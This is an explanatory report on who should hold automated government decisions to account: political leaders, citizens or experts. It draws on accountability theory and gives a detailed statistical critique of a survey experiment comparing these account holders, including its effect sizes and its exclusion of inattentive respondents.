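# Who should hold automated public decisions to account: political leaders, citizens or experts?

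## What it means to hold an automated decision to account

Governments use algorithms and AI systems to decide, or to help officials decide, how to treat individual people and firms. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) describes software that predicts crime for police, appraises teachers for schools and helps fire departments choose which buildings to inspect first. Usually the software recommends and an official decides, but in rarer cases no human steps in. The term "automated public decision" covers both. When such a decision is wrong, someone needs the standing to demand an explanation and to act if the explanation is inadequate. This could be a political leader, a citizen or an expert. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared all three in a survey in China, and respondents rated citizens highest in the role.

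An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A city's welfare office runs a system that calculates housing subsidies. When a claimant applies, the system collects her tax and employment records and proposes €300 a month. An official glances at the figure and confirms it. She should have received €450, but the system counted wages from a job she had left in the spring. The office now underpays her by €150 a month, and it probably underpays others who left their jobs at about the same time.

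### Explaining, being judged, facing consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an "actor" (the account giver) and a "forum" (the account holder). The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes his definition as particularly influential in work on algorithms. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, an article on the litigation over a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, keeps this relationship but specifies that what must be explained is an algorithmic system.

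The process begins with information, so in the subsidy case the office would have to disclose which records the system used, what rule produced the €300 figure, and what the official looked at before confirming it. Busuioc argues that automation makes this step harder. Engineers often cannot trace how a machine-learning model they built produced a particular output, vendors treat their models as trade secrets, and a model may use thousands of factors at once. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its maker did not disclose the method, and outsiders learned of a possible racial bias only when journalists at ProPublica compared the predicted scores with the defendants' later records.

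The next step is to question the office and judge its answers. Why did the system treat an old job as current? Had anyone tested it on people who had recently lost work? Did the official have the time, or the means, to notice the error? For Busuioc, this step separates accountability from transparency, since an office can publish a great deal without having to defend it. Some of the questions are more about values than errors. A designer who makes the system slow to drop old wages accepts that it will underpay some claimants so that it overpays fewer others. Busuioc regards such choices as political, even when a programmer makes them and nobody else knows there was a choice.

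The last step is consequences. Scholars have disagreed about whether a relationship without sanctions still counts as accountability, and Bovens sides with those who say it does not. He requires that consequences be possible, whether or not anyone imposes them in a given case. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anybody but still gets people their money back. For an automated decision, the consequences might be back payment, a corrected rule, a reprimand, a cancelled contract or bad press. The account holder need not impose them personally. Audit offices, for example, typically expose a failure and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

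A relationship counts as accountability only if it contains all of these elements. A press release from the welfare office explaining its error does not qualify, because it isn't addressed to anyone in particular and nobody gets to reply.

### Many hands and many eyes

It is hard to say who should answer for the €150 because so many people had a part in it. The official confirmed the amount, a manager told her to clear forty files a day, a company wrote the software, another agency supplied stale employment data, and a procurement team accepted the product. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, and it predates computers. Bovens describes four ways for an account holder to deal with it. The holder can treat the organisation as a single actor and hold it responsible. It can call on the person at the top to answer for everyone below. It can hold any member responsible for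 the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions about guilt. Or it can judge each person by what he or she contributed. He thinks this last approach is the most morally adequate, but it requires the most investigation, and every extra supplier adds to that work.

People have more excuses available when a decision involves software. Cooper and colleagues discuss four barriers to accountability that one of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, identified in 1996. One is many hands, and the other three could easily arise in the subsidy case. The developer could say that all software has bugs. The official could blame the computer, which cannot answer for the mistake. And the vendor's contract could disclaim liability for a product that the vendor still owns.

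Scholars disagree about whether the system itself could be the account giver. Some legal scholars have proposed attaching liability directly to AI systems. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the literature and analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals in *No One to Blame*, object that nobody can imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse, so no one bears the blame directed at it. Busuioc similarly holds that the humans who build, buy and use the system are the ones who must answer for it. A chatbot has nothing to lose, though it could still supply information for the explanatory step.

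The subsidy calculator makes one decision at one moment, whereas AI agents carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) points out that accountability for agents has to cover the whole sequence, and that findings about single decisions may not apply to them. Agents also rely on tools from outside suppliers, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that many of these suppliers fall outside the categories of the EU's AI Act. Nearly all the evidence on account holders concerns systems that make single decisions.

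Public bodies also face the problem of many eyes, which means they answer to several account holders at once, each with its own criteria. A city council may ask what the subsidy system costs and whether voters are angry. A court will ask whether the office followed the statute, and a statistician will want the error rate. The office can satisfy one of them and fail another on the same facts. Busuioc expects AI to enlarge this group too, with new ethics, standards and audit bodies joining the courts, parliaments and ombudsmen. The two problems often occur together. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) describes medical systems in which the data collectors, the AI company and the hospital each answer to a different authority under different rules, with poor communication between them and many opportunities for scapegoating.

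### Political, social and professional accountability

Bovens sorts account holders into five types. Three correspond roughly to leaders, citizens and experts. The other two, courts and administrative bodies such as auditors, matter a great deal in practice but are not part of this report's comparison.

Political accountability means answering to elected or governing leaders. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and accountability runs back up the same chain. For the subsidy, the account holder would be the minister for social affairs or the city council's welfare committee, which can summon the head of the office and cut the budget. Bovens also includes voters, because they are at the top of the chain. But voters are far removed from the claimant's file, and an election is an imprecise way to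 correct it.

In social accountability, the office bypasses the chain and answers directly to citizens, to its clients or to groups that represent them. A panel of residents, perhaps chosen by lot, or an association of benefit claimants could play this role. Bovens is cautious about such arrangements because the office usually takes part voluntarily, or out of a sense of moral duty, and the panel often cannot impose consequences. He leaves open, as an empirical question, how many of them amount to full accountability. A panel that hears the welfare office explain itself but does nothing further has completed perhaps half of the process.

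Professional accountability, in Bovens's usage, means answering to one's peers, as a doctor does before a medical tribunal. If the official is a registered social worker, her professional body could examine whether she should have confirmed the figure. Software developers usually have no equivalent body. Researchers who study public attitudes therefore tend to widen the category to include outside experts. In the subsidy case, these might be statisticians and specialists in welfare law who judge the system by the standards of their fields. Including them is reasonable, but it changes the relationship, because a tribunal can strike a doctor off the register, while outside experts have only the powers that somebody gives them.

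### What accountability is not

Holding a decision to account differs from making it. The citizens' panel in the example does not set the claimant's subsidy, and a respondent who wants citizens to oversee the office is not asking them to vote on it. Accountability also differs from advising. If the city consults residents before it buys the system, Bovens classes their contribution to the policy as participation, because nobody has yet done anything that needs justifying and nobody faces consequences. He admits that participation and accountability can be hard to separate. An office that expects hard questions about its system later, for example, will design it more carefully.

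Holding an automated decision to account is most easily confused with having a human review it. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found that it described something completely different. According to the interviewee who told the story, the client might otherwise not have received the right care plan. Several of the study's participants wanted a "human in the loop" to keep somebody accountable.

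Review of this kind catches errors before they do harm, and it gives an account holder an identifiable person to question. But the reviewer is an account giver. In the subsidy case, the human in the loop was the official who confirmed €300, and a second official who checked her work would also have to explain their part in the decision. Busuioc therefore wants account holders to examine both how the system produced its output and what the human did with it.

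### Acceptance and performance

Suppose the city gives the job to a citizens' panel. Claimants say they trust the office more, but the system keeps counting old wages because nobody on the panel thought to ask about employment data. The panel has raised perceived legitimacy, which is how far people regard a decision as rightful, without improving the decision. Now suppose an expert committee does the job instead. It improves the decision by finding the fault within a week, but the claimants have never heard of the committee and are still convinced that the office is cheating them. Showing that perceived legitimacy has risen therefore takes different evidence from showing that decisions have improved.

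Researchers usually measure perceived legitimacy by asking people whether they accept a decision, trust the body behind it and consider it fair. Bovens offers three other tests of whether an arrangement works: whether democratically legitimate bodies can monitor the office and change its behaviour, whether the account holder has enough investigative power and strong enough sanctions to deter abuse, and whether the office learns from its mistakes. An arrangement can do well on one test and badly on another. Judicial review, for example, restrains abuse of power but also lets unelected judges override a legislature. Bovens expects good accountability to increase public acceptance eventually, but he treats this as an indirect effect and sets it aside as difficult to evaluate.

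Acceptance still matters because an office depends on claimants to supply accurate records and report anything that looks wrong, and people who think the process is rigged may do neither. But a survey that favors citizens over experts is evidence about acceptance, and it doesn't show which of the two would have found the €150.

### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence on acceptance comes from vignette experiments, in which respondents read a short description of a case and researchers vary a detail at random. One group might read that city leaders oversee the subsidy system, another that citizens do, and a third that experts do. The descriptions are otherwise identical, and everyone answers the same questions.

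Each participant reads a version chosen at random. If people could choose, those who already distrusted experts might pick the citizens' version, and their general distrust would distort the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, education, trust in government and every other trait, including those nobody measured, so any difference in ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the wording. This method does not make the sample representative of a country, and it cannot show that people would react the same way to a real cut in their own income.

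Respondents often answer on a 7-point scale, on which 1 might mean "do not trust at all", 4 the midpoint and 7 "trust completely". The average scores show both how the groups rank and how favourably respondents view each one. If citizens score 5.2 and experts 5.0, citizens rank first, but respondents on average view both favourably.

Whether 0.2 points is a lot depends on how widely individual answers scatter. Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, takes this into account by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of answers:

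d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 1.0, the difference between 5.2 and 5.0 gives d = 0.2. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

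Statistical significance differs from effect size because it also depends heavily on sample size. A difference of d = 0.1 would usually be significant at the conventional 5 per cent level with about 1,000 people in each group, but usually not with 100. A statistically significant preference for one account holder can therefore be real but very slight.

Conjoint experiments vary several features at once, so researchers can compare how much each one matters, which they cannot do with a vignette experiment that varies only the account holder. A respondent might choose between two ways of running the subsidy system, one with a citizens' panel, a 5 per cent error rate and no human review, the other with an expert committee, a 10 per cent error rate and review of every case. The respondent then does the same for several more randomly assembled pairs. Because each feature varies independently, researchers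 can average over all the combinations and estimate how much each one affects the choice. If respondents pick arrangements with a citizens' panel 54 per cent of the time and those with an expert committee 50 per cent, switching from experts to citizens raises support by 4 percentage points. If halving the error rate raised support by 20 points, respondents would care far more about getting the right amount than about who demands an explanation when it is wrong.

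## The case for political leaders, for citizens and for experts

Arguments about who should oversee a system like the subsidy calculator usually start from a view of whom the welfare office works for. The case for leaders is that they have power over the office, the case for citizens is that they live with its decisions, and the case for experts is that they can understand a technical answer. Each case is weaker on the considerations that support the other two.

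### Leaders and the chain of delegation

The case for leaders starts with how the office got its power. In 2000 the political scientist Kaare Strøm described parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation, and *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2003), which he edited with Wolfgang Müller and Torbjörn Bergman, traces that chain in 17 West European countries. The book treats two of the middle links separately, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, and from the cabinet to individual ministers. In a city, the council has parliament's role. The claimant who lost €150 a month can complain to a councillor, who can question the politician in charge of welfare, who can then question the office.

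In this chain, the politician in charge can order and fund back payments, tell the office to change the rule and refuse to renew the vendor's contract. A residents' panel or a committee of statisticians that found the same fault would normally have to ask her to do those things. She can also weigh the subsidy against everything else the city pays for. Adjusting the system to underpay fewer people costs money that could have gone to schools, and voters can remove a politician whose choice they dislike.

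But the chain is long, and people along it have reasons not to demand answers. Voters choose a politician on dozens of issues at once. The politician may have approved the purchase of the system herself, in which case a hard inquiry would embarrass her as well as the office. Strøm argued that parliamentary government is generally better at screening people before they take office than at checking what they do afterwards. Defenders of political accountability can reply that the opposition wants to embarrass the governing party, and that auditors and ombudsmen find facts that politicians cannot. That reply is fair when there is a scandal, but less convincing when the issue is €150 a month, spread over people who changed jobs in the spring and don't know that they have anything in common.

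### Citizens and the claim of those who bear the decision

Participatory democrats think an occasional vote gives people too little control over the institutions that govern them. On their view, anyone harmed by a decision is entitled to question it, even without credentials or public office. That person may also know things that nobody else does. The claimant, for example, knows that she left her job in the spring, whether the letter about her subsidy made sense, and what happened to her rent when the money fell short. A panel that included people like her might ask about employment records early on.

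Automation gives this argument some urgency. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* lists a smaller role for voice in politics and fewer occasions for civic engagement among the harms of government by algorithm. In *Transparency's AI Problem*, Hannah Bloch-Wehba argues that publishing documents will not restore either. She finds American freedom-of-information law too reactive and too easily blocked by secrecy and private contractors, and she wants the public engaged in continuing oversight instead. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Ugur Aytac goes further and proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with authority over the algorithms of large online platforms. His proposal concerns private companies, and he supports it partly because it would restrain them without giving governments much more power. Such a board would also be independent of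 the minister, which is useful when the system belongs to the government. But because the board would govern the algorithm, someone else would need to hold the board to account.

The main objection to giving the job to a dozen residents is that they are not the public. Nobody elected them or can vote them out. The article on algocracy extends the philosopher Cristina Lafont's criticism of political "shortcuts". Lafont objects to letting panels chosen by lot take binding decisions, because everyone outside the panel would have to defer to people they never chose. Open meetings have a different problem, because they tend to attract people with time, confidence or an organisation behind them.

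Supporters of citizens' panels can respond by proposing a more limited role, in which the panel only questions the office and publishes a judgement. Elected leaders would still decide the consequences, and nobody would have to defer to the panel. Selecting members by lot reduces the advantage of organised groups, although people can still decline to take part. However, the panel would then depend on politicians' attention, which it was supposed to replace.

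### Experts and the wish for disinterested decisions

An account holder without expert knowledge can ask questions but cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose the office tells its account holder that the error came from "normal latency in the employment feed". A councillor or a resident may not know whether that is a good explanation. A statistician would ask how often the feed is out of date and whether the error rate is higher among people who recently changed jobs. A specialist in welfare law would ask whether the statute allows old wages to count at all.

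How much expertise it takes to hold an automated system to account depends on the system. In *The Automated State* (2024), Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom points out that many notorious American failures did not involve machine learning. The software applied if-then rules that a person with no programming experience could have printed out and followed. Engstrom suspects that the larger problem is crude tools in small, underfunded agencies that lack the staff to supervise them. Those agencies need someone competent to check the tools, but not necessarily an expert in neural networks.

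Another argument for experts is that the public may prefer them. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse concluded that most Americans have little appetite for taking part in politics but want assurance that decision-makers are competent and not enriching themselves. They would be content with a democracy that works out of sight, provided they could step in if it went wrong. A committee of salaried specialists with no stake in the subsidy budget seems to fit that wish well, unlike a panel that asks residents to give up their weekends.

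However, expertise does not settle the questions of value in a system's design. A statistician can work out how many claimants the office will underpay at each setting, but her training does not tell her how many is acceptable. Experts are also not always disinterested, since the people who understand a commercial system best often work for the company that sells it. The committee can address the first problem by publishing the trade-off and leaving the choice to the council, and the city can address the second by hiring specialists who have no contracts with the vendor. Leaving the choice to the council works only if the specialists notice that they have reached a question of value.

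### Pamuk on explanations that create dependence

The case for citizens assumes that they can use what the office tells them. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the two most popular ways of explaining an algorithm leave citizens dependent on someone else.

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. An applicant refused a residence permit might learn that she needed more money in the bank. The method is cheap, works on models that nobody can interpret, and tells the applicant what to do next. Pamuk grants that it increases her "power-to", meaning her ability to get what she wants. But the applicant sees only one of many possible routes to a permit, cannot check why the system offered that one, and has to accept it on authority. The state has therefore gained power over her.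 Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to stop drinking or move house if they want their child back. They would have little choice but to comply, whether or not the advice made sense to them, and their compliance would make the system's predictions look more accurate.

Counterfactuals are more useful in the subsidy case than in Pamuk's examples. A claimant who read "you would have received €450 if your file had shown no wages since April" in her letter could spot the mistake at once. But neither she nor anyone else could learn from the letter that the office had made the same mistake with other people. This supports Pamuk's main complaint that counterfactuals explain a result by facts about the applicant and leave out the design of the system.

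The other approach is transparency, in which the office discloses how the model works and which inputs influenced its output. Since nobody can read a complex model directly, specialists often build a simpler one that imitates it and interpret that instead. Pamuk sees two difficulties. First, the simpler model may match the original poorly, and the people who build it decide which parts to copy closely. Second, most citizens cannot understand the result, so somebody has to explain it to them. Officials often do not understand their own systems either, and they hire outside specialists, in many cases from the firm that designed the tool. These intermediaries can choose what to stress and what to leave out, and no existing procedure makes them answer for it. Pamuk accepts that disclosure is better than total secrecy and helps experts find errors, but she argues that it shifts power mainly to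 the experts.

Her alternative is what she calls a system-level justification. She lists five things that a government might have to justify:

1. why one person received a particular result
2. why the decision rule is a good one
3. why the designers chose to optimise a particular measure
4. how they trained the system to do so, and how well it does
5. how the system affects different groups and the relations between them

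Counterfactuals and transparency deal with the first two. Pamuk wants governments to focus on the other three, because people can judge a purpose, a trade-off or a pattern of winners and losers without following the calculation. The welfare office would have to say in public why it set the system to avoid overpayment more than underpayment, and who had lost money as a result.

She also asks what standard the public should use to judge the answer, and borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In forensic accountability, a judge or auditor compares conduct with existing rules. In agent-centred accountability, someone who acts on another person's behalf owes that person an account, and the person who receives it sets the criteria for judging it. Pamuk thinks the second kind suits machine learning, because a system that finds new patterns in data also creates new classes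 of winners and losers, much as a change in the welfare budget would. On this view, complying with the law is not enough. The algorithm that graded British school-leavers during the pandemic broke no law, according to Pamuk, but the government's explanation of its design led to protests and the departure of two senior officials.

Pamuk's argument favours citizens as the audience for an explanation, but it does not require a citizens' panel. The hearing could take place in a legislature, at a public meeting or in a deliberative body, and protest and the press also count. She adds that none of this will help without an engaged public and an effective way to punish officials. Citizens would still depend on others to verify the facts. If the office announces that it underpaid only 2 per cent of claimants, citizens can debate whether that is tolerable, but someone with access to the data and the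 skill to analyse it has to check the figure.

### Engstrom's doubts about democratising government AI

Engstrom is sceptical of proposals to "democratize AI" through participatory design, impact assessments and audits. He finds many of them vague and their effectiveness unproven. He also finds them largely redundant in the United States, because a federal agency that makes an important rule must already publish a notice, invite public comments and defend its final choice in writing.

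More demanding proposals, such as opening the code or explaining every decision, would be new, but Engstrom expects them to have drawbacks. They would make cautious officials more cautious, and well-funded interests use procedural rights more readily than poor claimants do. If extra scrutiny applied only to algorithms, agencies might avoid useful tools and keep human procedures that are no better. He cites American disability benefits, where some adjudicators approve 10 per cent of claims and others 90 per cent. He also thinks the right amount of disclosure depends on the task. Disclosure may make sense for welfare benefits, but publishing how a tax agency chooses whom to audit would help people avoid being audited.

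He expects courts and agencies to adapt ordinary administrative law, with more technical staff inside government, though he expects little from the courts. American judges defer particularly to agencies' scientific and predictive judgements, and most ask only whether a model falls "within the range of scientific defensibility". This deference is a kind of trust in experts, but the experts work for the agency being held to account.

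The charge of redundancy applies to some proposals but not others. Notice and comment takes place before a rule takes effect, so it covers proposals to consult people about a system in advance. It does not replace what Pamuk wants, which is for officials to defend results afterwards, when the office knows whom it underpaid. Engstrom himself mentions that some local agencies are subject to very little administrative law, so new procedures at a city welfare office, for example, may not duplicate anything. His warnings about cost are harder to answer, and they apply to ministers' inquiries and expert audits as much as to citizens' panels.

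### Account holders who do not use their powers

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that an account holder with powers will use them. Researchers took it from principal-agent theory, an economic model in which a principal, such as a minister, delegates work to an agent, such as an office, that knows more than she does and may drift towards its own aims. In the model, the agent withholds information and the principal tries to get it. In 2015 Thomas Schillemans and Busuioc, in *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, highlighted findings that did not fit this model. Agencies were often willing to explain themselves, and the problem was that ministers, parliaments and other forums took little interest, which is known as forum drift.

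Many public agencies are willing to be held to account. *Why do public agencies seek accountability?* (2023) cites studies of national and European agencies, municipalities and social-service providers that voluntarily adopted accountability practices. Thijs de Boer lists possible motives in *An Exploration of the Link Between Motivational Drivers of Accountability-Seeking Behaviour*. An agency may want to compensate for weak official oversight, avoid stricter rules, or simply do what it thinks proper. It may also want to protect its reputation, an explanation that Busuioc and Martin Lodge put forward in 2016.

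On their reputation-based account, people give and demand explanations partly to look competent to an audience that matters to them. An office explains itself to those whose good opinion it needs, and the account holder puts in effort where it will help its own reputation. This would explain why a politician can attack a subsidy system in the week it makes the news after ignoring it for three years. Experts would have a similar incentive to look for faults that impress their colleagues and to neglect dull ones, such as an out-of-date employment feed. Residents' panel members' careers don't depend on the outcome, so they have less reason to grandstand but also less reason to study the technical details. An office that volunteers to answer to such a panel may do so because it expects the council to be tougher.

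Forum drift is therefore a problem for all three candidates. A good arrangement needs both the right account holder and someone who will notice if that account holder stops asking questions.

### An account holder who answers to the public

In *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues start from Bovens's pair of actor and forum and ask what compels the forum to keep making demands. They propose adding a third party, the public, to whom the forum must itself answer. Elections are one way to arrange this, but the paper concentrates on another, the courts, mainly in the United States.

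Their model is environmental law. Under a 1969 American statute, certain projects need an assessment of their environmental effects before they can get a permit. Opponents who think an assessment is inadequate sue the agency that accepted it rather than the developer, since suing the developer would usually require them to show direct, material harm. Many lose, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the agency a reason to read assessments properly. Over time, litigation also helped bring new subjects into the assessments, including the concentration of pollution in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. An equivalent for the subsidy system would require an assessment of the system's likely errors, which a supervisory body would have to approve. An association of claimants could then sue that body for never asking about employment data.

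Members of the public who go to court over harm done by an algorithm currently face three obstacles. First, developers control most of the documentation and have a motive not to investigate harms for which they might become liable. Second, claimants need standing, the right to bring a case at all. American federal courts require an injury that is "concrete and particularized", a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a remedy the court can order. A woman who can prove that she lost €150 a month might meet this test, but an association worried about errors that have not yet come to light probably would not. Third, claimants need expert testimony, even when their complaint is that an expert body has failed. Judges decide whether to admit such testimony partly by whether other specialists accept its methods, and specialists have not agreed on how to measure the harm an algorithm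 does.

Metcalf and colleagues concede that people harmed by an algorithm may never organise, particularly if they are poor or the harm is spread thinly. In Engstrom's account of American law, lawsuits also tend to reverse individual errors without changing the design of the system. The three-party model is still useful for comparing political leaders, citizens and experts. Elected leaders already answer to the public, however loosely, but an expert committee or a panel chosen by lot does so only if someone creates a way for the public to hold it to account.

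### What each theory predicts

Most of these authors argue about who ought to hold an office to account. We can use their arguments to predict survey results only if we assume that ordinary people find the same reasons persuasive.

If respondents think in terms of delegation, they should prefer political leaders, and more strongly when the description mentions that the account holder can impose penalties. This prediction is weaker where people did not choose their leaders. Wang and colleagues ran their survey in China, where voters do not elect the national leadership in competitive elections, so a high rating for leaders would have to come from something else, such as confidence in the government. Participatory theory predicts that respondents will rate citizens highest, with the largest lead among people who depend on the decision.

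Both arguments for experts predict that respondents will rank experts first, but different results would count against each. If respondents care about the ability to question a technical answer, the experts' lead should grow as the system becomes more complicated, and a higher ranking for citizens would clearly count against the theory. Stealth democracy is harder to refute. It holds that people want competent decision-makers without selfish motives, so respondents could rate experts lower if they suspected them of working for the vendor. To test it, a researcher would have to ask separately how competent and how self-interested each account holder seemed.

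The other arguments lead to few predictions about how respondents would rank leaders, citizens and experts, and to more about what would raise or lower support for each. If Pamuk's reasoning matches public opinion, citizen oversight should gain more support when the office explains its goals and their effects in plain language than when it releases a list of parameters. Respondents who expect forum drift should care more about whether the account holder has ever made an office change anything than about its title. Those who share the concern of Metcalf and colleagues should rate any account holder higher if the public can challenge it. A survey that varies only the account holder's title cannot test these predictions. Nor can it test Engstrom's worry about the burden of extra scrutiny, because respondents would need to know how many weeks that scrutiny adds to the wait for a subsidy.

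## The experiment that compared all three account holders

Wang and colleagues expected their respondents to rate oversight by experts above oversight by citizens, but the respondents rated citizens higher. On trust, citizens came first, political leaders second and experts third, although the gap between leaders and experts was too small to distinguish from chance. The citizens' lead was also small, so the researchers' methods matter, especially their choice of whom to leave out of the analysis.

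### Nine versions of one welfare decision

Each respondent read about a welfare decision that a public body made with the help of AI, and imagined being the person it affected. Nothing in the scenario went wrong. Wang and colleagues randomly varied the account giver (the AI system, its developer or the official who used it) and the account holder (political leaders, citizens or experts).

The experiment combined three account givers with three account holders to make nine versions, a 3 × 3 factorial design. In the housing subsidy example, one version would have the official explain the €300 to a group of citizens. In another, the software company would answer to political leaders, and in another the system would explain itself to experts. The researchers can use each rating both to compare account givers and to compare account holders. To compare citizens with experts, for example, they can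 use every version that mentions either group, whoever does the explaining.

Each person rated three of the nine versions by answering questions about perceived legitimacy, including trust. The 978 people in the final analysis gave 2,934 ratings, an average of 326 for each version and 978 for each account holder. In *Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?* (2024), Brummel and de Blok had already studied accountability to citizens and to politicians in the Netherlands. Wang and colleagues added experts to the comparison.

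Wang and colleagues tested four hypotheses and found support for all except their prediction that experts would beat citizens. That prediction is natural if people want an account holder who can tell a good technical answer from a bad one. Citizens beat experts instead, which the researchers attribute partly to the Chinese context.

### How far ahead citizens were

Citizens scored 0.117 points higher than leaders on trust and 0.183 points higher than experts. The table also includes the gap between leaders and experts, calculated by subtraction, and converts each gap into a probability.

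| Comparison on trust | Gap in points | Cohen's d | Chance that a random rating of the first exceeds one of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens over leaders | 0.117 | 0.087 | 52% |
| Citizens over experts | 0.183 | 0.134 | 54% |
| Leaders over experts | about 0.07 (not significant) | about 0.05 | 51% |

The last column assumes that ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread for every account holder. If we subtract a random rating of a version with experts from a random rating of a version with citizens, the difference averages 0.134 standard deviations, and its spread is √2 times that of a single rating. The chance that the citizens' version is rated higher is therefore the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 0.134/√2, or 0.095, which is about 54 per cent. The two sets of ratings would overlap by about 95 per cent.

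The published figures for account holders are consistent with one another. Dividing a difference between two means by its d should give the standard deviation, and both differences in favour of citizens give about 1.35 points.

The evidence for citizens' lead over experts is also stronger than the evidence for their lead over political leaders. If all 2,934 ratings came from different people, each gap would have a standard error of about 0.06 points, the amount by which chance alone would typically shift it. The lead over experts is about three times that, but the lead over leaders is only 1.9 times, just short of the 1.96 that the conventional 5 per cent test requires. In fact each person gave three ratings, which usually makes the estimates more precise because researchers can allow for some people giving high marks to everything. The lead over leaders seems to need that extra precision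 to pass the test.

### Officials, developers and the AI system as account givers

Respondents saw humans as more legitimate account givers than AI systems, and officials as more legitimate than developers. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues misleadingly describe humans as more legitimate "account holders" than AI systems, when they mean account givers. No version of the vignette put an AI system in charge of oversight.

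The result fits Busuioc's view that the people who build, buy and use a system must answer for it, and it suggests that the public cares which of them does. In the subsidy case, respondents would rather hear from the official who confirmed the €300 than from the company whose software calculated it. The company might still give the better explanation, since it is more likely to know why the system counted old wages.

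The direction of these differences is clear enough, but their size is uncertain. The coefficients and effect sizes that Wang and colleagues publish for account givers do not imply a single standard deviation, whereas those for account holders do. One possible reason is that the coefficients and effect sizes for account givers refer to different contrasts, such as officials against AI systems for one and officials against developers for the other.

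Wang and colleagues also explored whether the effect of the account holder depends on who gives the account. They found, for example, that political leaders did relatively well when developers gave it. Leaders could do relatively well without coming first. If they scored 0.2 points below citizens when an official answered and the same as citizens when a developer answered, they would have gained 0.2 points relative to citizens. Such a pattern would make sense if people think it takes a politician to stand up to a technology company, since a minister can cancel a contract and a residents' panel cannot.

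However, the experiment was too small to reveal much about such combinations. Each combination had about 326 ratings, and an interaction compares four combinations. If the ratings are again treated as independent, an interaction would have to reach about 0.3 points to be statistically significant, which is well above the citizens' entire lead over experts. Repeated ratings lower that threshold somewhat. False positives are also a risk, because a 3 × 3 design allows four independent interaction tests for each outcome. Even if no real interactions existed, at least one of the four tests would be significant at the 5 per cent level about 19 per cent of the time. The result about leaders and developers is a good hypothesis for another experiment to test.

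### The people whom the researchers removed

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,672 people and excluded 694 of them (42 per cent), including 578 who had failed an attention check. They excluded people after showing them the vignettes, which can undo the random assignment that the whole comparison relies on. Excluding inattentive people before anyone saw a vignette would have been harmless.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, use an imaginary civics class that aims to raise voter turnout to explain the problem. A researcher assigns students to the class at random, measures their interest in politics afterwards, and then compares turnout only among those with low interest. The class has already raised the interest of the students who were easiest to persuade, so those who are still uninterested after taking it are unusually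 hard to persuade. The uninterested students who never took the class still include many who could have been persuaded. The class may therefore appear to reduce turnout even though it didn't.

An attention check can sort people in the same way if the version they read affects whether they pass. Perhaps a version with experts seems more technical, and some people skim it who would have read about citizens with care. Comparing failure rates across versions is not enough to rule this out, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove with a small counterexample. Adapted to account holders, it involves three equally large groups of people whose trust is either 0 or 1 and does not depend on who does the overseeing:

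- Trusting people, who always answer 1, pass the check after reading about citizens but fail it after reading about experts.
- Some distrustful people, who always answer 0, fail after reading about citizens but pass after reading about experts.
- Other distrustful people, who also always answer 0, pass either way.

A third of respondents fail the check in each version, so the failure rates look balanced. But average trust among those who remain is 0.5 in the citizens' version and 0 in the experts' version, so citizens appear to be far ahead although nobody prefers them. The example is deliberately extreme, but its failure rate is close to the 35 per cent of recruits who failed the check in the Chinese experiment.

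Such differences also occur in practice. Aronow and colleagues repeated an American survey experiment on support for using nuclear weapons and kept the people who failed its check. Two versions had similar failure rates, 6.4 and 7.5 per cent, but women made up 25 per cent of those who failed in one and 64 per cent in the other. Dropping people who failed had made the original finding look weaker than it was, so exclusions do not always exaggerate an effect.

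Aronow and colleagues also work out how much can be known about the people who would pass the check whichever version they read. If each respondent in China had seen only one account holder, and 35 per cent had failed under each of the three, nothing could be known about these people. The three failure rates add up to more than 100 per cent, so everybody might fail at least one version.

The actual design offers some protection against this, because each person rated three versions and excluding someone removes all three ratings. If a respondent rated one version with each account holder, dropping her would remove one rating each for citizens, leaders and experts, and the comparison would remain fair. The protection is weaker for people whose three versions did not cover all the account holders. Whether people pass the check is much more likely to depend on the version if the check is a question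 about who oversaw the decision than if it is an instruction to tick a particular box.

Even if the remaining comparison is fair, it covers only the 58 per cent of recruits who were not excluded. If the excluded people had no preference between citizens and experts, which is plausible for people who were not paying attention, the citizens' lead among all recruits would fall from 0.183 points to about 0.11. The lead would disappear only if the excluded people preferred experts by about 0.26 points, a stronger preference than the attentive respondents showed for citizens. The exclusions are therefore more likely to have inflated the lead than to have created it.

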